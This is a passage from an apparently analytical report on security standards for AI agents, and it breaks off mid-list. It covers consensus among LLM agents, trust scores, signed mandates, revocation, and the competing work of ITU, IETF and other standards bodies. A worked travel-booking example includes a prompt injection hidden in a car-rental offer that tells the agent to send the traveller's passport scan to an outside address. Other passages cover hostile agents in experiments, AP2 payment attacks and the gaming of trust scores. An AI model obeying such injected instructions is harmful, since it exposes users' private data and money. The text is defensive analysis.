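To prevent one false complaint from deciding a vote, the voting service shall ban an agent only if the votes rely on evidence from at least two sources that do not draw on each other. To test this, the assessor gives all ten voting agents the same forged complaint. The service passes if it does not ban the accused agent, even if all ten vote for the ban.

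A genuine victim with only one piece of evidence would have to wait for a ban, but each company could stop dealing with the suspected agent in the meantime.

### Experiments with language-model agents

LLM-based agents may also fail to agree at all. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of four, eight or sixteen agents to settle on a whole number between 0 and 50. No agent preferred any number, and a result was valid only if an honest agent had first proposed it. Even without hostile agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. Success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

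Most failures were deadlocks, and the agents rarely settled on an invalid number even when the researchers added hostile agents. Without hostile agents, the larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that hostile agents might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Both were small models from the Qwen3 family, so these rates are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

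A deadlock can be a security problem if a hijacked agent keeps its access while the others debate whether to ban it. Better models cannot remove this risk entirely, because no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement if messages may take arbitrarily long and even one participant may crash, a classical result cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The marketplace therefore needs a default for votes that time out, such as a temporary suspension.

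Anand and Pappas (2026) found in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that simple code can help. They had 15 honest agents play a similar game against a varying number of hostile ones. In theory, a suitable algorithm could tolerate up to seven hostile agents. Without help, the honest agents often failed against only two, and success rates ranged from 0% to 80% across sets of just ten runs.

The researchers then added a filter that sorted the proposals and removed the highest and lowest before the honest agents saw them, with as many removed from each end as there were hostile agents. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when it assumed six hostile agents and there were fewer. However, the hostile agents always proposed extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler attacker could propose numbers within the honest range. They also used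 a very small model, and the filter depends on sorting, which works for numbers but not for plans or contracts.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system in which some agents write answers, others score them independently, and an aggregation method limits the influence of hostile scorers. It reports that the system tolerated hostile agents and chose better answers. But the scorers could still share a blind spot, and such methods cannot correct one that most of the scorers have.

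The experiments support extending ITU's division between judgement and fixed rules to voting. Ordinary code would count votes, apply deadlines and record the result. A standard that let agents negotiate agreement in free text would lose guarantees that conventional software has provided for decades.

### Trust scores

ITU-T Study Group 17 is preparing a technical report, XSTR.atcp, on how agents can measure and communicate their trust in each other. The group says the report will cover trust scores, confidence intervals, statements of trust tied cryptographically to an agent's identity, and ways to combine scores when several agents work together.

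Suppose 98 of the freight agent's last 100 checked reports were correct. Its score might be 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 93% to 99%. After 10,000 reports with the same success rate, the interval would shrink to about 97.7% to 98.3%. Publishing the interval helps distinguish an agent with a long record from one that has been lucky a few times. A signature on the score would prove who issued it, which agent it describes and that nobody has changed it, but it would not prove that the issuer counted honestly.

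Scores are easy to game. An agent could complete a thousand 10-euro deals honestly, then use its excellent score to steal 50,000 euros. A fraudster could create a hundred agents that praise each other. An agent with a bad score could return under a new identity. A score may also become outdated without any fraud if a supplier replaces the model the agent used to earn it.

A standard could reduce these problems by requiring each score to come with the task, the sums involved, the model version, the period and the issuer. It could also exclude ratings from agents with the same owner. New agents should start with low limits, which makes a fresh identity less valuable. But a score with all this information is close to a summary of test results, and a careful company might prefer the results themselves.

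Combining scores is harder because the result depends on how often agents fail together. Suppose three agents check every payment and each misses 10% of frauds. Together they miss 0.1% of frauds if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones. The individual scores are identical in both cases, so XSTR.atcp would need data on joint failures before it could combine them safely.

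A single trust score can also hide a weakness. ITU includes security, privacy, safety and resilience in its idea of trust. An agent that is always available and never leaks data, but often misreads invoices, could have a good average score and still be a bad choice for handling payments.

### Signed statements of intent

Another planned report, XSTR.aam, describes an "accountability manifest". SG17 intends the manifest to link an agent's identity to the purpose its operator declares and the agent's operating limits. The report will also cover ways to verify intent and keep the record of responsibility intact when agents delegate work.

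The freight company might sign a manifest for an agent that "reports delivery status to customers and does not negotiate prices". If the agent later offers a discount for early payment, the payments agent's code could reject the message as outside the declared limits. In a dispute, the signature would prove what the freight company had declared, so the company could not claim that it had authorised the agent to negotiate.

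The manifest could not prove that the freight company was sincere or that the model was pursuing the declared purpose. A hijacked agent that falsely reports a delivery is still reporting delivery status, which the manifest allows, so software that compares actions with the manifest would not flag it. "Intent verification" can therefore mean checking that actions match a declaration, or making an uncertain inference from behaviour, but it cannot mean observing the operator's intent directly.

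Operators could also game the manifest by declaring something as vague as "supports logistics", which permits almost anything. A standard could prevent this by requiring a list of permitted actions. Operators could also sign several versions and produce whichever one suits them in a dispute. To prevent that, the standard could require the agent to attach the manifest's number and hash to each message, which would give the payments company its own evidence of which version applied.

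SG17 calls the contents of both XSTR.atcp and XSTR.aam "normative", but they are technical reports, so they would not set requirements unless SG17 turned them into Recommendations.

### Does "trust" add anything?

Each stage of the trust lifecycle can be described using only evidence and permissions. The payments company establishes trust by granting the freight agent permissions based on evidence. It evaluates trust by collecting more evidence, degrades it by narrowing the permissions and revokes it by removing them. A sceptic could therefore argue that standards should specify evidence and permissions and drop the word "trust", because it makes vague promises easier to write.

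The sceptic is right about individual requirements, because an assessor cannot test whether a system is "trustworthy" or "safe to use". SG17 seems to have run into this problem with X.Max-trust, a draft trust framework for telecommunications networks. SG17 says the current text incorporates the findings of an audit, including a definition of trust.

Evidence alone does not determine an agent's permissions. Two companies could see that an agent got 98 of 100 reports right and reasonably set different limits on it, because one can afford a loss that would bankrupt the other. Trust, in this sense, is the decision to rely on an agent despite a risk that the evidence cannot remove. A standard cannot make that decision for every company, but it can require each company to record the risk it accepts, who accepted it and what evidence would change the decision.

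## How the three levels work together in one transaction

A traveller who lets an agent buy a trip also accepts a risk, and usually has no finance department to track it. In Hodjat's example from the 2025 workshop, which Digital Watch transcribed, a consumer's agent negotiates with the agents of three travel companies. Suppose the companies are an airline, a hotel and a car-rental firm. The traveller wants to stay in Lisbon from Tuesday to Friday for at most 1,500 euros, and to personally approve any non-refundable purchase above 300 euros.

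### From setup to withdrawal

The table gives one important requirement for each step, although most steps need requirements at other levels too. The wording is illustrative, and "provider" means the company that runs the traveller's agent.

| Step | Requirement | Level | Who must meet it | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | The signing screen shall show every spending limit and accept only the traveller's signature | Technical | The provider | The signed limits |
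| Discovery | Each company's agent shall present a credential from an issuer that the provider recognises | Ecosystem | The three companies | The credentials and the result of each check |
| Negotiation | The agent's code shall send each company only the details the traveller has listed for it | Technical | The provider | A log of what each company received |
| Payment | A person shall approve every non-refundable purchase above 300 euros | Governance | The provider, which has to ask, and the traveller, who decides | The signed approval and the seller's receipt |
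| Fault | A named employee shall review each security alert within 15 minutes and inform the traveller | Governance | The provider | The alert, the time of the review and the decision |
| Withdrawal | Every party that accepted the agent's credentials shall refuse new orders from it within 60 seconds of a revocation | Ecosystem | The payment provider and the three companies | The signed revocation and the refused orders |

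Inside a company, employees carry out the governance duties. A traveller has no employees, so most of these duties fall to the provider.

At setup, the traveller signs the limits on a screen that the agent's model cannot alter. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, has such a screen, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the screen to run on ordinary code without an LLM. There, the traveller can approve a finished purchase or sign an "open mandate", a set of conditions for purchases the agent makes alone. Under an open mandate, the agent signs a "closed mandate" for a specific purchase, and the seller and the payment companies check it against the conditions.

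According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the check on purchased items does not support splitting one open mandate across several purchases, so the traveller needs a mandate for each company. The simplest way to keep the total within 1,500 euros is to set a limit on each mandate, such as 700 for the flight, 600 for the hotel and 200 for the car.

The agent can learn how to deal with a company from a file that the company publishes at a standard web address. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which works with AP2, uses such files to list what a business supports. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the two sides use signed mandates only if both support them. The file does not prove that the hotel exists, so the agent also needs a credential from a recognised issuer.

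During the negotiation, the airline's agent may ask how much the traveller can afford. The provider could keep the 700-euro limit in code that tells the model only whether an offer is acceptable. The model then could not reveal the exact limit, even to a skilled attacker. But the airline could estimate it by starting at 900 euros and lowering the price until the traveller's agent accepts, so the code should also reject offers well above the usual fare.

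The airline offers a non-refundable fare of 480 euros, and the traveller approves it. A hash ties the payment to the airline's signed offer, so the agent cannot use the approval for a different ticket. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts. AP2 allows the parties to use these records in a dispute but does not specify how long anyone has to keep them.

Software can check that 480 is less than 700, but not whether the traveller would mind landing at two in the morning. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) recommend reporting a pass or fail for the limits separately from an openly uncertain estimate of whether the purchase matches the user's wishes. They also criticise the name of Verifiable Intent, a standard from Mastercard and Google, because cryptography cannot verify an intention. The FIDO Alliance (2026), a standards body known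 for secure logins, is using both AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for its own specifications.

The traveller also approves a hotel room for 510 euros. The agent pays a 60-euro deposit and has until 18:00 to pay the other 450. At 17:20, the car-rental firm's agent sends an offer with hidden instructions for the traveller's agent to send a passport scan to an outside address. The traveller's agent tries to send the scan, but its code blocks the message and alerts the provider, where an employee confirms the attack and calls the traveller. At 17:30, the traveller withdraws the agent's access.

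### Where one level depends on another

The 300-euro threshold is a governance rule, but detecting a fare split into two cheaper one-way tickets requires a complete record of purchases. The payment provider should keep this record, since a hijacked agent could leave purchases out of its own log.

Withdrawing the agent's access requires a way to identify the agent separately from the traveller. If they shared a password, stopping the agent would also lock the traveller out, with half an hour left to save the hotel room. The agent therefore needs its own key, which all three companies must recognise.

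Trust signals depend on tested behaviour, so a trust score for the hotel's agent means little if nobody has tested its current version. Bhatia and Neuman describe a similar problem with scores that estimate how well an action matches a user's wishes. A company that receives another company's score can accept it without checking, redo the assessment without the original conversation, or ask for the conversation and intrude on the user's privacy. They consider a score alone worse than none if the recipient accepts it without checking. A laboratory's test report on the hotel's agent would be easier to share, because it need not contain any customer's data.

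### Removing one level at a time

Without the governance level, the agents are still well tested and can still identify one another, but nobody has to act on an alert. The code still blocks the passport scan, but the alert goes to a mailbox that no employee reads, and the hijacked agent never pays the hotel. The traveller learns at the reception desk that they have no room, even though each company can show that its own software passed its tests.

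Without the ecosystem level, each company has a tested agent and a responsible manager, but the traveller's agent cannot check whom it is dealing with. An impostor copies the hotel's description and collects the 60-euro deposit. When the traveller complains, the real hotel's manager promptly and truthfully replies that the hotel has no such booking. The impostor's agent has no verified owner, so the traveller does not know whom to pursue.

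Without the technical level, everyone knows who owns each agent, but nobody has tested the agents or the code around them. The passport scan reaches the attacker, and a signed log may later prove which agent sent it. Payments have the same weakness. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built a test system for AP2 because no complete public deployment was available. They listed 48 threats, eight of them high-risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They conclude that valid signatures alone do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent, because an attacker can manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs.

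Like David C, AP2's designers assume that some prompt injections will succeed, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker and use the signed conditions to limit the damage. This protects money better than information, since a spending limit doesn't stop an agent from leaking a passport scan.

Even the spending limits depend on well-tested code. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for not using one open mandate for overlapping purchases. Payment companies "may" reject such purchases but do not have to, so a badly built agent could buy two flights under the same 700-euro limit if the payment company did not check.

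### Traceability and the traveller's privacy

An investigator would want to see every message from the negotiation, but the messages may reveal that the traveller uses a wheelchair or is visiting a clinic. ITU warned in its workshop record that agents can collect and retain more data than necessary, possibly without consent.

*PAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft, strongly favours privacy. The agent discloses only what its mandate permits, and it discards its identifier after each session. This might make it harder for the hotel to prove, six months later, whose agent accepted a cancellation fee.

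As a compromise, AP2 gives the seller the mandate that describes the purchase and the payment companies the one that authorises the payment. Both mandates contain the same hash, so the parties can match them in a dispute without routinely sharing everything.

However, these records do not cover the negotiation, where the attacker placed the hidden text. The provider could keep the negotiation log encrypted, open it only for a dispute or a security investigation, and delete it after a fixed period. If investigators discovered an attack after that period, they would no longer have this evidence.

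### Human approval and offers that expire

Suppose the airline's offer lasts only 20 seconds and the traveller is in a meeting. If waiting for approval loses the offer 60% of the time, and the next-best fare costs 40 euros more, each request for approval costs an average of

0.6 × 40 = 24 euros

The threshold rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it prevents. Here, asking the traveller is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad purchase, multiplied by the share of bad purchases the traveller catches, exceeds 24 / 480, or 5%. For an ordinary flight from a known airline, the product is probably lower.

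An open mandate avoids the wait because the traveller approves the conditions in advance. AP2's example is an agent that buys two concert tickets near the stage as soon as they become available, for no more than 1,000 dollars. If the seller or payment provider cannot confirm that a purchase meets the conditions, it can still send the purchase back for the user's direct approval, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*.

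A deadline should not replace approval, because a dishonest seller could then put a 20-second limit on every bad offer. An offer that falls outside the signed conditions should lapse, even if the traveller sometimes misses a bargain.

### Fast revocation and a half-finished booking

When the traveller withdraws the agent's access at 17:30, the agent has paid 480 euros for the flight and 60 for the hotel deposit. If the payment provider blocks all further payments, the attacker cannot spend any more, but the hotel will not receive the 450 euros due by 18:00. The traveller then loses the deposit and has a flight to Lisbon but nowhere to stay. Bhatia and Neuman describe a similar case in which a security monitor rightly stops an agent from giving a letting agency too much personal data, and the user forfeits a deposit on a flat.

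Payment companies have not settled what should happen to payments that an agent has already scheduled when the mandate is revoked. In *Cancel a mandate (ALPHA)*, from the payment provider Dakota, revoking a mandate also cancels outstanding payments. In Dakota's *Cancel a mandate (BETA)*, the payments stay on the schedule and fail on their due date because no mandate authorises them. The hotel goes unpaid in both cases, but under the beta rules the traveller might see a payment scheduled for 18:00 and assume that the room will be paid for.

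Cancelling a booking also requires authority. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) treats an undo step as a separate operation that needs its own permissions, can fail and may not reverse every consequence. An agent that has lost all access cannot cancel anything. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the undo step to the permission to act, so that permission to book a room would include the means to cancel the booking.

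Few researchers have studied this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any mechanism for rolling back an agent's actions, and that none measured how well an agent's outside actions can be undone after its authority has lapsed.

Making the purchases in a different order can reduce the possible loss. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes the saga pattern, which divides a long task into small steps, each with an operation that undoes it. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The software makes the reversible bookings immediately but holds the email until the whole transaction is ready. If a step fails, it cancels the bookings in reverse order. In one test, it blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone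 out and released all 500 valid ones.

If the traveller's agent had bought the non-refundable flight last, the attack would have put only the 60-euro deposit at risk instead of 540 euros. But a cheap fare may expire while the agent arranges the hotel and car. Atomix is also a prototype that runs under one operator, and it cannot make three companies confirm their bookings at the same time.

### An order of precedence

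A standard could state in advance which requirement gives way in a conflict:

The agent's provider and the payment provider shall apply four rules, with earlier rules taking precedence, to prevent attackers from exploiting conflicts between requirements. First, once the agent's access is revoked, it shall make no new purchases and disclose no further information. Second, code outside the agent shall let the traveller complete or cancel each unfinished booking, and if the traveller does not answer in time, the code shall follow the choice the traveller signed at setup. Third, an offer that expires before the traveller approves it shall lapse unless it meets conditions the traveller has already signed. Fourth, the providers shall keep the records needed for disputes and security investigations, and open the traveller's personal details only for those purposes. To test the first two rules, the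 assessor revokes a test agent's access after it has paid a hotel deposit, then ignores all messages. The providers pass if the agent can make no further purchases or disclosures and the code completes or cancels the booking as the assessor chose at setup.

In the Lisbon case, the code would pay the hotel its 450 euros shortly before 18:00 if the traveller had chosen completion and could not be reached. The risk is fairly small because the traveller approved this hotel and this price before the attack. But if the attack began earlier than anyone realised, the code might complete a fraudulent booking, so it should leave any doubtful booking to the traveller. ITU mentions a "let-go button" alongside the stop button, and handing over unfinished bookings could be one use for it.

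The provider also has to know beforehand which actions it can undo. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions in advance as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible, and requiring explicit authorisation for irreversible ones. The traveller could then see at setup that the flight is non-refundable and decide whether the agent may buy it first.

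The argument against a fixed order is that the worst outcome differs between users and industries. Someone who has booked an overnight carer may be in more danger from a missed booking than from a hijacked agent. Someone hiding from a violent partner may need their address kept secret even in a dispute, while a bank may have a legal duty to disclose its records.

A published order also helps attackers plan, because anyone who can trigger a revocation knows what the code will do next. Dakota accepts a revocation only from a recognised signer other than the one the mandate authorises. This prevents a hijacked agent from revoking its own mandate, but it does not stop someone who has stolen another signer's key. Bhatia and Neuman also object that developers may put less effort into preventing faults if recovery becomes easy and reliable. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis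 and give no measurements.

The first rule is the best candidate for a fixed requirement, because few people would want an agent to make new purchases after they have withdrawn its access, and revocation works only if every company responds the same way. For the other rules, a standard could require providers to publish their own order of priority, show it to users at setup and pass a test that they follow it. A service that books carers could then put completing a booking ahead of privacy, while a shelter could put privacy first.

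## Who should write the standards, and when

A rule on revocation protects the traveller only if the payment provider, airline, hotel and car-rental firm all follow the same one. Some organization has to write that rule, and all of these companies have to accept it before too many agents depend on incompatible rules.

### The case for standardising now

Arnaud Taddei, who chairs SG17 and works for the technology company Broadcom, thinks standards should be written now. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he predicts a wave of agent-based products and says "we have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner". For now, each provider protects its agents in its own way. According to Web Summit Qatar's *AI, gen AI and the Agentic AI gold rush*, Taddei accepts that early standards might stifle innovation, but he considers the likely financial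 losses from incompatible systems a bigger danger.

Incompatibility gets more expensive as the number of systems grows. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the draft record of a July session in Vienna, reports that Suhas Nandakumar described dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of carrying messages. He called the result an "n-squared" problem. If developers want to connect every pair among *n* frameworks, they have to build

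*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

custom connections. That is 66 for 12 frameworks and 276 for 24. With a common protocol, 24 frameworks need only 24 adapters. The custom connections are also a security problem, because each is another place where a developer may forget to check who is calling.

Insecure practices are also harder to correct later. A company that connects 400 agents to its systems through shared passwords will have to reconnect all of them when a standard requires separate credentials.

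### The case for waiting

Other speakers at the Vienna session wanted to wait. Stephen Farrell argued that agents would have to pass on very complicated authorisation data, and that nobody had built a proof of concept showing they could do this safely. He suggested letting others build one first and then filling the gaps. Grace Rachmany pointed out that "fragmentation" could be another name for early experimentation.

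Later events support their caution. Several companies proposed a new protocol layer for sessions, which link successive messages into one continuing exchange. Five days later, MCP's developers released a version without protocol-level sessions. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls this version a break with the earlier standard. Jonathan Rosenberg, a supporter of the new layer, took MCP's difficulties with sessions as evidence that agents need a separate protocol for them. Even so, a security standard that required every MCP message to carry a session number would already be out of date.

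Committees can also write an outdated picture of the threats into a standard. Nannini and colleagues report that the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late to inform the drafting of prEN 18282, the planned European standard on AI cybersecurity. The January 2026 working documents did not reflect them.

The arguments for acting now and for waiting apply to different requirements. A rule that the payment service must refuse unlisted accounts does not depend on how MCP handles sessions or which model the agent uses. Rules on separate credentials and revocation are nearly as stable. Committees could standardise these now and leave trust scores, negotiation protocols and fixed pass marks for models until later. They could test a proposed requirement by asking whether it would still make sense today if it had been written two years ago.

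### What survived of OSI

In *What's the point of the ITU in cybersecurity?*, a TelecomTV interview recorded in November 2025, Taddei compares the work ahead to the OSI model of four decades ago and says that standards bodies are at the beginning of "a new OSI model for AI".

OSI is an awkward precedent because only parts of it succeeded. Its seven layers became a common vocabulary, and engineers still describe a router as working at "layer 3". But the internet mostly adopted TCP/IP, which researchers had already built and were running, instead of the protocols that committees wrote to fill those layers.

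X.509, the certificate standard, came out of the same effort and did much better. Taddei cites it as an ITU contribution to security that is still relevant. Internet engineers could adopt its certificates without the rest of OSI.

If agents follow the same pattern, SG17's definitions and self-contained components are the most likely to succeed. A full set of agent protocols from a committee would have to displace MCP and A2A, which companies already use. In Vienna, Santosh Pallagatti asked why the MCP and A2A communities would rebuild their systems on a new IETF layer.

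Large frameworks carry a similar risk. Eliot Lear reminded the session of an earlier IETF framework that arguably nobody ever deployed, and Brian Trammell proposed finding the smallest set of building blocks that agents need. Taddei opposed the framework in the IETF's proposal. At least four of SG17's own drafts on agents have "framework" in their titles, so the same advice may apply to them.

The OSI precedent is less useful for predicting what happens if SG17 fails, because companies that ignore a security standard may adopt nothing in its place. Those that ignored OSI's protocols adopted TCP/IP because they needed some way to connect their computers.

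### SG17's programme and the pace of agents

ITU-T Study Group 17 (SG17) expanded its programme on agents from 8 texts to 25 at its meeting in June 2026. Fifteen of the 25 belong to Question 16, a group for AI security that SG17 created in April, and six belong to its identity group. Their subjects range from agents in public health services to agents that defend mobile networks. SG17's list labels ten of the texts as technical reports, so no more than 15 are likely to set requirements.

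Several of the main texts are not due until 2027 or 2028:

| Draft | Added to the programme | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Security requirements for single agents (X.S-AIA) | April 2025 | March 2027 |
| Terms and guidelines for agents' identities (X.dpidm-aAI) | Before June 2026 | December 2027 |
| Security evaluation methods for agents (XSTR.sem-AIA) | Before June 2026 | December 2027 |
| Security of agents' calls to other agents and tools (X.S-AIAI) | June 2026 | First quarter of 2028 |
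| Security of autonomous agents (X.aaia-sec) | June 2026 | Late 2028 |

Google launched A2A in the same month that ITU registered X.S-AIA. By August 2026, A2A had reached version 1.0, while X.S-AIA was still seven months from completion. Models change even faster than protocols, so the drafters of X.aaia-sec have to write for models that do not exist yet.

Taddei defended the pace at the launch of FG-TIDA, the focus group on trust and identity, saying that SG17 was "deliberately taking the time to get the foundations right", according to ITU. Taking time is reasonable for definitions and rules on outcomes, which should last, but it is harder to defend for test methods, which developers need while they build their agents.

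SG17 had little chance to bring the dates forward at its autumn meetings. It met in Chongqing in September to work on drafts and received 137 contributions across all its subjects, according to ITU (2026). One was the Republic of Korea's *1st baseline text for XSTR.id-AA-dis* (2026), for a report on decentralised identity. ITU had planned only brief online plenaries for October and December, to announce the January events and agree on letters to another ITU body. The next full plenary runs from 20 to 29 January 2027.

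### Who is writing what

Flanagan (2026) observes in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* that new groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly. She found less direct duplication than one might expect between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web. The table lists the bodies that matter most for agent security and one current piece of work for each.

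| Body | Current work relevant to agents | Main level | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | Security requirements for single agents | Technical | ETSI's baseline |
| IETF | Proposed working group on agent communication | Ecosystem | MCP and A2A |
| ISO/IEC | Draft standard 24970 on logging by AI systems | Technical | European drafts on logging and oversight |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, baseline security for AI | Technical | SG17's X.2211 |
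| CEN-CENELEC, two European standards bodies | prEN 18282 on AI cybersecurity | Technical | ETSI's baseline |
| NIST | Planned practice guide on agent identity | Ecosystem | IETF and SG17 drafts on identity |
| TC260 | GB/T 45654-2025, basic security for generative AI services | Technical | ETSI's baseline |
| Open-source groups | MCP version of 28 July 2026 | Ecosystem | The proposed IETF group |

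The ISO/IEC, ETSI, CEN-CENELEC and TC260 texts cover AI more generally and apply to agents only as one kind of AI system.

NIST's role is partly to coordinate other people's work. Its *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes a programme that CAISI launched in February 2026. The programme supports industry-led standards, US leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST also requested comments, and it planned to begin meetings with particular industries in April.

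Taddei admits that SG17 and other bodies have started similar work. He told TelecomTV that agents arrived so suddenly that standards bodies could not coordinate, and that SG17 and ETSI were looking for solutions such as a common text. Their general texts on AI security (ETSI's EN 304 223 and SG17's draft X.2211) illustrate the problem. If the two differ, a company that sells in many countries may need to test the same agent twice.

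The work of ITU's own study groups also overlaps. In ITU's *LS on the progress of the Correspondence Group on SG17 Strategy* (2026), Study Group 17 (SG17) told the IETF that it wants to be ITU-T's lead group for AI security. But Study Group 21 has its own Recommendation on how agents work together. In August, the Ukrainian company Management Company Elixir submitted a *Proposed reply to SG21 liaison statement on Recommendation ITU-T F.748.93* (2026) for SG17 to send. Study Group 11 has also started a report on signalling between agents, announced in ITU's *LS/o on the initiation of new Technical Report QSTR.ACC* (2026).

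Some overlap between standards is useful while nobody knows which design is best. For instance, comparing two competing test methods can reveal weaknesses in each. Competing definitions of "agent identity" have no such benefit, because anyone writing a later standard has to choose one.

### SG17's letter to the IETF

Standards bodies coordinate mainly through formal letters called liaison statements. SG17 sent one to the IETF on 26 June 2026 with six requests, to be answered by 31 August:

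1. share its plans for the security, identity and trust of agents
2. compare its work with SG17's 25 texts, ideally in a table, to find overlaps
3. take part in SG17's July workshop and in FG-TIDA
4. agree on a common set of identity layers for people and agents, starting with X.dpidm-aAI
5. suggest ways to align the leadership of the two organisations
6. let SG17 present its work at the IETF's July meeting.

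The comparison table is probably the most valuable of these, since it would take little effort and help both organisations avoid duplicate work. The common identity layers would be harder to agree on, because the IETF's engineers would be joining a draft that others had already shaped. ITU's *Terminology and design guidelines for Agentic AI identity management* lists four supporters of that draft, X.dpidm-aAI: Thales, NEC, Soonchunhyang University and the Korea Internet & Security Agency.

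The IETF replied on 1 September, according to ITU, but only ITU members can read ITU's copy of the reply, IETF's *LS/i/r on Agentic AI, prior and after the SG17 5th plenary* (2026). The IETF marked an earlier letter from SG17, about its AI security strategy, as dealt with. Another earlier letter, ITU (2025), asked for feedback on the report of the July 2025 workshop and still had the status "Action Needed" months after its deadline of 1 December.

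*IAB Report to ISOC BoT* (Dhody, 2026) names the ITU's SG17 as an example of "rising external attention" to agents. Dhody chairs the Internet Architecture Board, which manages the IETF's relations with other standards bodies, and wants to direct this interest towards "genuine interoperability needs" within the open standards process. In Vienna, Taddei asked the IETF to use the ITU's work and not to redefine identity. Both want to avoid duplication, but each would prefer much of the work to be done in their own organisation.

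The IETF has not settled its own plans either. In a non-binding show of hands in Vienna, participants voted 154 to 51 to form a working group on agent communication with the proposed charter, but also voted 124 to 38 that its initial scope was wrong. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes an earlier session, in March, that tried to summarise work on agents at the W3C, the mobile standards body 3GPP and the Linux Foundation.

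### The gap between the groups

FG-TIDA will mainly cover the ecosystem level rather than bring all three levels together, even though anyone can join it and its members are to work with other standards bodies. ITU excludes agent protocols and AI governance from the group's scope. The exclusion of governance may not be complete, because the list of possible projects includes human oversight and the assignment of accountability. SG17 has no text mainly about governance, ISO/IEC 42001 sets no technical limits on agents, and the IETF's proposed group would leave agents' behaviour out of scope.

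When several groups divide up standards work, they can leave gaps. The proposed IETF charter calls for agents whose actions people can audit and whose access they can revoke. It leaves identity to other IETF groups, which work on credentials for running software. Those credentials expire, so Naveed Ihsanullah asked in Vienna which group would cover the lasting owner of an agent.

Suppose an auditor investigates a payment that an agent made eight months ago. The log contains a valid signature from a credential that expired the same day. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to assign responsibilities, SG17's data model could include a field for the agent's owner, and an IETF protocol could carry that field to the bank. Even if each standard works as intended, the auditor may not find the owner if the company stores the owner's name in one system and the agent's credential comes from another.

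SG17, the IETF and ISO/IEC could find such gaps without a new organisation. They could take one case, such as the traveller's booking, and check together whether their drafts produce the evidence an investigator would need. One of the three would then need to take responsibility for any missing item.

### Who proposes the drafts and who gains

Companies and states write the drafts in SG17, and a fairly small group does most of the work. Taddei told TelecomTV that ITU's participants are mostly from Asia, especially China, Japan and South Korea. For a workshop on agent security during the Chongqing meeting, ITU listed a moderator from vivo and speakers from Fudan University, ZTE and China Unicom. Holding the meeting in China partly explains that list, but vivo and ZTE also support X.S-AIA. SG17's membership is broadening. Amazon, Cognizant and Thales have joined, and Google has proposed its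 first texts. Debora Comparin of Thales chairs FG-TIDA, with Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair.

A company gains when a standard resembles what it already sells. Taddei gives an example from his own career. Symantec, which Broadcom later bought, found that every customer had a different definition of a security operations centre. It offered SG17 its own approach, which the group merged with a very similar Japanese one and published as X.1060. Taddei says some of his customers later described their needs to him in X.1060's terms without knowing he had helped create it. Such a standard saves customers from vague contracts, but also gives the original supplier a head start.

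States gain influence and markets from standards. China asked Taddei to promote SG17 in the West because it needed evidence that SG17's standards were global. NIST is just as open about national interest in its announcement, where it writes of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". Rivals can still cooperate, though. Taddei recalls that the US, Canada and the UK helped China establish AI texts in SG17 because the proposals were good.

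The best argument for an intergovernmental process is that it includes countries without large AI companies. Taddei estimates that about 30% of African countries have begun to adopt X.1060. His interviewer, Patrick Donegan, had never heard of anyone using it in more than ten years of covering cybersecurity. Both can be right, because companies in richer countries often have older arrangements they don't want to replace. Governments are also better placed than engineers to decide who should bear the loss when agents from two companies fail together.

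An industry-led process puts more weight on whether a design works. MCP's developers could change their protocol in July and find out quickly whether companies adopted the new version. SG17 accepted 71 of the 78 new projects proposed in June 2026, on agents and other subjects. ITU presents this acceptance rate as a sign of quality, but it may also mean that SG17 rejects too few proposals.

However, industry-led groups are also unbalanced. In Vienna, 137 people were willing to write or review drafts, but only 42 were willing to implement the protocols. The companies behind the proposal included China Mobile, Huawei and Alibaba, and China Mobile also supports several SG17 drafts. Moving work from ITU to the IETF therefore changes who makes the final decision more than it changes who writes the text. People like the traveller, who use agents but do not build them, have little say in either process.

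The IETF is more open to scrutiny than the ITU. It published the names, arguments and votes from its Vienna meeting, while many working documents of the ITU's SG17 are open only to members. The ITU could publish its drafts on agents and still leave the decisions to its members.

A sensible division of work would leave protocols to the IETF and open-source groups, where developers can test them in use. ITU and ISO/IEC would focus on common terms, required outcomes and the duties of an agent's owner. Those are the parts governments are most likely to write into law.

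### How a standard gains legal force

In the European Union, a standard can gain legal weight while remaining voluntary. For the AI Act, the process works as follows:

1. The European Commission asks CEN-CENELEC to write standards for particular requirements of the Act.
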